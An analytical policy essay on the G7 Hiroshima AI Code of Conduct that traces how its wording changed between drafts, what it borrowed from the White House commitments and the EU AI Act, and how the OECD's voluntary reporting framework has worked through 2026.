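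Bogen and colleagues still see value in the exercise, because some organisations found that filling in the form helped them spot gaps and sort out who was responsible for what. Among other changes, they recommend that companies disclose which parts of a report an independent auditor has examined, who the auditor was and what they found. That would let readers separate verified claims from unverified ones without requiring the OECD to judge the reports.

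### The 2026 revision

On 28 May 2026 the OECD launched version 2.0, which has different questions for companies that build models, companies that build applications on them, and companies that only use them. It combines tick-boxes with written answers, so readers can count how many organisations report a given practice. This addresses part of the complaint about comparability, but not the one about verification. The OECD now states in a disclaimer above the list of reports that it does not "review, screen, verify, or redact" them before publication.

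By the end of November 2026, the OECD listed 35 reports from that year, up from 25 in 2025, and about two-thirds of the first year's organisations had reported again. The growth came partly from a wider range of participants, as the OECD intended. The new reports include one from RATP, the Paris transport operator, and several from small consultancies and start-ups. The total is therefore a poor measure of how well the framework covers developers of the most capable models, for whom the G7 wrote the Code.

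More than 50 organisations pledged in May to complete the new questionnaire, according to the OECD (2026). Amazon, Mistral AI and SoftBank were among them, but none of the three had a 2026 report on the list by the end of November. They may just be late, since reports that arrive by 15 January 2027 will still count towards the OECD's next analysis. But the framework's original rules require a new report at least every 12 months, and the reports from Amazon and SoftBank were older than that. Both reports were still on the public list with no note that they were out of date, so a reader could discover the lapse only by comparing dates.

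No one checks whether companies comply with the Code or publishes the names of those that break it, although the EU reportedly demanded both in 2023. Within its own territory, the EU has the AI Act. The OECD's *Bridging frameworks*, a guest post from a French AI safety centre, compares the questionnaire with the Act and its code of practice for general-purpose models. The centre found that 80% of the questions concern topics that the EU rules also cover, though the match was strong or partial for only 58% of those. A company can therefore reuse some of its EU paperwork in a G7 report.

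The outcome is closer to the position Bloomberg attributed to the United States, but it is not exactly "no oversight". American companies now answer a standing international questionnaire, which the OECD says "contributes to monitoring" the Code. In practice, it combines two of the four options in the Commission's survey, because companies assess themselves and a trusted international organisation publishes the results. The G7 (2026) digital ministers, including the American one, commended the revised framework in Paris in May. They also planned talks on making different AI risk assessments easier to compare, but made no plans to verify companies' answers.

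## What do the successive drafts show about who gave way?

The G7's wording mostly became firmer between September and October 2023, then mostly softer between the October draft and the final texts. The documents show this fairly clearly, but not who asked for any of the changes. A government may drop a phrase because a partner objects, because its own lawyers find a problem with it, or in exchange for something it wants more. Companies may also have influenced the later changes, since the Commission surveyed outsiders after the October draft.

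The September list is only ten lines in a ministers' statement, so it contains little detail. The October draft is a full set of principles, which readers can compare line by line with the final version, the G7's *Hiroshima Process International Guiding Principles for Organizations Developing Advanced AI System*. The Code of Conduct has no published earlier draft, so where it goes beyond the October draft, the negotiators may have added the passage in the last two weeks, or it may have been in an unpublished version all along.

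### What came from the White House commitments

The September list closely follows the commitments by US companies that the US government published in July. The table pairs each item on the list with the closest commitment in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), which contains the full text.

| September list | Nearest White House commitment | Shared wording |
|---|---|---|
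| 1. Safety measures before deployment | Internal and external red-teaming | "societal risks" |
| 2. Vulnerabilities after deployment | Rewards for outsiders who report flaws | "vulnerabilities" |
| 3. Public reporting | Public reporting | "domains of appropriate and inappropriate use" |
| 4. Information sharing | Information sharing | "information sharing among" |
| 5. Risk management and governance policies | None | None |
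| 6. Security controls | Protection of model weights | "cybersecurity and insider threat safeguards" |
| 7. Identifying AI-generated content | Identifying AI-generated content | "develop and deploy mechanisms" |
| 8. Research on risks | Research on societal risks | "prioritize research" |
| 9. Global challenges | Society's greatest challenges | "greatest challenges" |
| 10. Technical standards | None | None |

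All eight White House commitments have a counterpart in the September list, and six of the eight pairs are close in both wording and subject. The first two pairs match less closely. For example, a company could take safety measures without red-teaming, and the September list does not mention rewards for people who report flaws. Technical standards appear in the White House text only as details of other commitments.

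The drafters almost certainly worked from the American text. The administration had announced in the same document that it would "work with allies and partners on a strong international code of conduct", so this was also what it wanted. The overlap is weaker evidence that the US government pressed for its text to be used. Japan, as chair, may simply have chosen the most complete text available, which leading companies had already accepted.

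The borrowing is even plainer in the Code's list of risks that companies should test for. The White House had listed five: biological, chemical and radiological weapons; hacking; the use of tools, including control of physical systems; self-replication; and societal risks such as bias. The G7 kept all five in the same order and reused much of the wording. Both texts refer to systems that can "lower barriers to entry" for weapons development, "the capacity to control physical systems", and models that make "copies of themselves". The G7 also kept the aside that hacking capabilities "could also have useful defensive applications".

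The G7 then extended the list to include nuclear weapons, interference with critical infrastructure, and models that train other models. It also added two new items, one on threats to democratic values and human rights and one on chain reactions that could affect a whole city. Any of the members could have proposed these. At the same time, it loosened the instruction that introduces the list. The American companies had promised to give the risks "significant attention", but the G7 asked only for attention "as appropriate".

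Inflection, which had joined the White House commitments in July, wrote in *We welcome the G7 Hiroshima Code of Conduct* that the Code "builds on existing commitments" and extends them beyond the United States. The company had some interest in this reading, because a code built on promises it had already made would require little more of it, but the texts support the reading.

### What came from the AI Act

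EU influence is harder to measure because the G7 mostly borrowed terms from the AI Act proposal and seldom whole sentences. One such term is "placing on the market", which is standard in EU product law and appears in the first article of the European Commission's *Harmonised rules on Artificial Intelligence (Artificial Intelligence Act)* (2021). The G7 ministers used it in the first two items of the September list. The White House commitments refer to "public releases" instead.

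The G7 added more of this vocabulary later. In the October draft, it wanted transparency reports clear enough for users to interpret a system's output and use it appropriately. Article 13 of the Commission's proposal had set nearly the same requirement for high-risk systems. The G7 then added "technical documentation and instructions for use" to the Code, both of which the proposal also required for high-risk systems. Neither term appears in the White House commitments or the October draft.

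The G7 probably took its wording on traceability from the OECD's 2019 AI Principles, although the European proposal also required traceability. The October draft and the final texts call for traceability of "datasets, processes, and decisions", and the OECD principles have almost the same phrase. All seven G7 countries had adopted those principles years before the talks, and the G7 said it was building on them.

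The paragraph on unacceptable systems partly matches the EU's 2021 proposal, which prohibited certain practices, such as social scoring by public authorities. In October the G7 drafters described some AI systems as "not acceptable", but they named broad harms, such as facilitating terrorism, rather than particular practices, and their voluntary text could not prohibit anything. Part of the paragraph also came from the G7 ministers' own September statement, in which they opposed uses of AI that "undermine democratic values".

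"Risk-based" is poor evidence of EU influence, although it is the phrase people most associate with the AI Act. No government had to give way to include the phrase. The ministers had called for "guardrails, based on risks" in September. The White House text cites an American risk management framework as a model, and CSIS found that regulators in all the G7 jurisdictions it compared were focusing on high-risk AI.

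### Principle 11

Principle 11 changed the most, and it shows how hard it is to tell who gave way. The September list had nothing on training data. The G7 ministers wrote only that they would "continue to consider" intellectual property and data protection as part of the principles, which suggests they had not agreed on what to ask for.

The October draft, which the European Commission published, added an eleventh principle, headed "Implement appropriate data input controls and audits". Under it, organisations "should commit" to safeguards, particularly before and during training, on three kinds of data: personal data, material protected by intellectual property rights, and other data that could give a model harmful capabilities. Despite the heading, the text did not specify what an audit would involve or who would do it.

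By 30 October the G7 had changed the heading to "data input measures and protections for personal data and intellectual property", dropping audits and replacing "controls" with "measures". In the text below, "should commit" had become "are encouraged", and the action was now to manage data quality to reduce harmful bias. The G7 had also removed the earlier October wording on data that could produce harmful capabilities, although this was the part of the principle most closely connected to dangerous models.

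The change was only partly a retreat. The drafters moved personal data and intellectual property up into the heading, which made them more prominent. They kept the sentence supporting transparency of training datasets in the principles, though they weakened it in the Code. The new wording on data quality and bias also resembles the AI Act proposal, which had an article on the quality of training data and required developers to look for bias in it. The G7 restored safeguards for privacy and copyright in the Code, but again only encouraged them.

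The phrase "data input controls and audits" in the October draft may well have come from the UK. Shortly before its AI Safety Summit, the UK government published *Emerging Processes for Frontier AI Safety*, a guide for companies that CSIS considers highly compatible with the Code. One of the guide's nine sections has that phrase as its title. The guide came out after the draft, so the UK could have taken the phrase from the G7, but it is at least as likely that British officials brought it to the talks. The removal of audits may therefore not show that the EU gave way to the United States, even though Vestager had suggested external audits in May and the American delegation reportedly opposed oversight.

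Several parties could also have been behind its removal. Matsuo, the Japanese government's adviser, had objected to a duty to disclose copyrighted training material, so Japan had a reason to want a looser principle. So did any company that answered the Commission's survey and did not want outsiders inspecting its data. The drafts show that a demand for audits lasted just over two weeks in public, but they don't show whether governments argued over it or, if they did, which one lost.

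### The other changes

From September to October, the drafters mostly strengthened the principles. In the September list, companies would only "endeavor" to find and fix vulnerabilities, and the drafters removed that word. They added incident reporting to the principle on information sharing. The ministers had asked companies only to disclose their risk policies and invest in security controls, and the drafters asked companies to implement both. They also extended the first principle, which had covered only measures before deployment, to the whole life of a system.

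Two changes went the other way. The drafters dropped environmental risks from the principle on research. They also changed "alignment with" technical standards to adoption "where appropriate", a phrase that appears twice in one heading in the European Commission's copy of the draft. The repetition is probably an editing slip, but it suggests that people were still revising the sentence shortly before the draft came out.

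After October, most of the changes made the principles less demanding:

- The principles had covered "advanced AI systems", and now covered only "the most advanced" ones.
- Companies should use watermarks and other ways to show where content came from "where technically feasible".
- They should have processes to evaluate and reduce risks throughout a system's life "where feasible".
- The data attached to AI-generated content had to identify the model "without including user information". In the final version it "need not include" such information.
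- Systems that "violate human rights" were no longer on the list of those that organisations should not develop or deploy.

Some of these changes bring the text closer to the White House commitments. "Need not include" is the American wording, which the October drafters had briefly made stricter. The commitments also covered only the most powerful models, and they required watermarks or similar methods only for audio and visual content. The October draft would have required them for all AI-generated content, including text, so adding "where technically feasible" removed a requirement that American companies had not accepted in July. This is consistent with American pressure, but an engineer from any country could have raised the same objection.

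The loss of "violate human rights" is probably less serious than it sounds. In the same sentence, the G7 still ruled out systems that pose "substantial risks to safety, security, and human rights", and it asked organisations to respect human rights in general. A lawyer may have objected that human rights treaties mainly bind states, so a company's product cannot, strictly speaking, violate them. The next paragraph of the principles similarly distinguishes what states must do from what companies should do.

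That paragraph also changed, from requiring states to "ensure" that human rights are fully respected in the October draft to requiring them to "promote that" they are in the final principles, which is weaker and hardly grammatical. Yet the G7 kept "ensure" in the Code, which it issued the same day. A government that insisted on the weaker verb as a matter of policy would presumably have insisted on it in both documents. Haste explains some of these differences better than bargaining does.

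A few changes made the text firmer but imposed little on companies. The drafters added "evaluation reports" to the information that companies should share, though only "as appropriate". They added datasets to the things that companies may need to secure. They also wrote that public reporting should help to "increase accountability", which explains why companies should report without requiring them to report anything more.

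### The clause on jurisdictions

The G7 also settled the wording on how jurisdictions could implement the principles before the consultation. In September, the G7 ministers wrote that jurisdictions could take a unique approach to the principles, "from legal frameworks, to voluntary commitments, and various other instruments". By October, they had shortened this to a sentence under which jurisdictions "may take their own unique approaches" to implementing the principles "in different ways". The final principles kept that sentence, and the Code's version differs only in referring to actions instead of principles.

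The longer version named the EU's instrument alongside the American one. The shorter version names neither, so the EU lost an explicit acknowledgement that a government might implement the principles by law. But the October drafters added the sentence about governments developing "more enduring" approaches. The September list has no equivalent, and the Commission could read the sentence as a reference to the AI Act.

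A favorable reading is that the clause made agreement possible by letting governments with incompatible plans for legislation approve the same list of good practices and each decide how to enforce it. This fits the Japanese government's later remark that the negotiators had needed some abstraction. It also fits the two uses that CSIS saw for the Code. Companies could follow it as common guidance wherever they operated, and governments could cite it or copy its content in their own rules.

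The objection is that the clause hides a disagreement without reducing it. The G7 could present "publicly report capabilities" as a common approach even if it is a legal duty with fines in one country and a suggestion in another. CSIS, which was sympathetic to the process, described the members' rules as a "patchwork" that companies had to navigate, and concluded that the Code was not specific enough to be useful guidance.

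The governments at least acknowledged openly in April that their policies might vary. The objection is stronger when applied to the agreement's results. An agreement that lets everyone continue as planned matters little unless it later changes what someone does. The best place to look for such a change is the EU, which was writing binding rules for the same models.

### Did following the Code count towards the AI Act?

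Under the EU's AI Act, developers of general-purpose models can use a code of practice to show that they meet their obligations. In early 2024, some members of the European Parliament hoped that the G7 Code could serve this purpose. They told CSIS that it was the best available starting point, and they wanted the G7 to develop it until it met EU requirements. Companies that complied with it would then have a "presumption of conformity", meaning that regulators would assume they complied with the EU's rules unless shown otherwise. CSIS estimated that the G7 had about 11 months, until February 2025, to produce a sufficiently detailed version.

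This was a hope, not a commitment. CSIS does not name the legislators or say how many there were, and they did not have the power to make the decision. The Japanese government funded the report and had an obvious interest in seeing its main diplomatic achievement recognised in EU law. CSIS also noted that the Code was still too vague for developers to implement.

There was also a legal obstacle. Laura Caroli explains in CSIS's *The EU Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI* that only harmonised standards, which European standards bodies write at the Commission's request, can provide a presumption of conformity. She expected the EU's own code to have a similar effect in practice, but it could not formally provide that presumption, so the G7 Code could hardly have done so.

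The G7 did not produce the detailed version. It spent 2024 on the reporting questionnaire. Independent experts drafted the EU's code separately, with nearly 1,000 participants, according to DLA Piper (2025). The AI Act required the drafters to take "international approaches" into account. The European Commission's *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) lists safety institutes and standards organisations as examples of these, but not the G7.

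The final version came out in July 2025. Like the G7 Code, it is voluntary, but it is much more specific. In the safety chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), developers of the most capable models promise to send the EU's AI Office a report on each model by the time they release it, with only short delays allowed. If a model contributes to a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, they must tell the AI Office within two days of learning of it. The G7 Code sets no reporting deadlines. None of the chapter's ten commitments mentions the G7 Code, and even following the EU's code is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance with the Act.

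So companies did not get the recognition that the legislators had wanted for them. But the Code's list of risks did influence the Act. In the Act's preamble, the European Commission's *Recital 110* lists risks that "international approaches have so far identified". All seven of the Code's risks appear there, in the same order and in nearly the same words, including the chain reaction that could affect "an entire city". The recital does not name the G7, but it repeats what looks like a typing error in the Code. The White House had written "design, acquisition, or use" of weapons. The G7 left out the first comma, and the EU's legislators copied "design acquisition, or use" into the recital.

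This supports what members of the European Parliament told CSIS about the Code inspiring parts of the Act. It also means that phrases from a voluntary American text of July 2023 reached EU legislation through the G7. The effect is limited because a recital explains a law and does not create duties by itself. But the EU's code of practice cites Recital 110 as part of the legal basis for its commitment on identifying risks, which companies that sign the code have to carry out.
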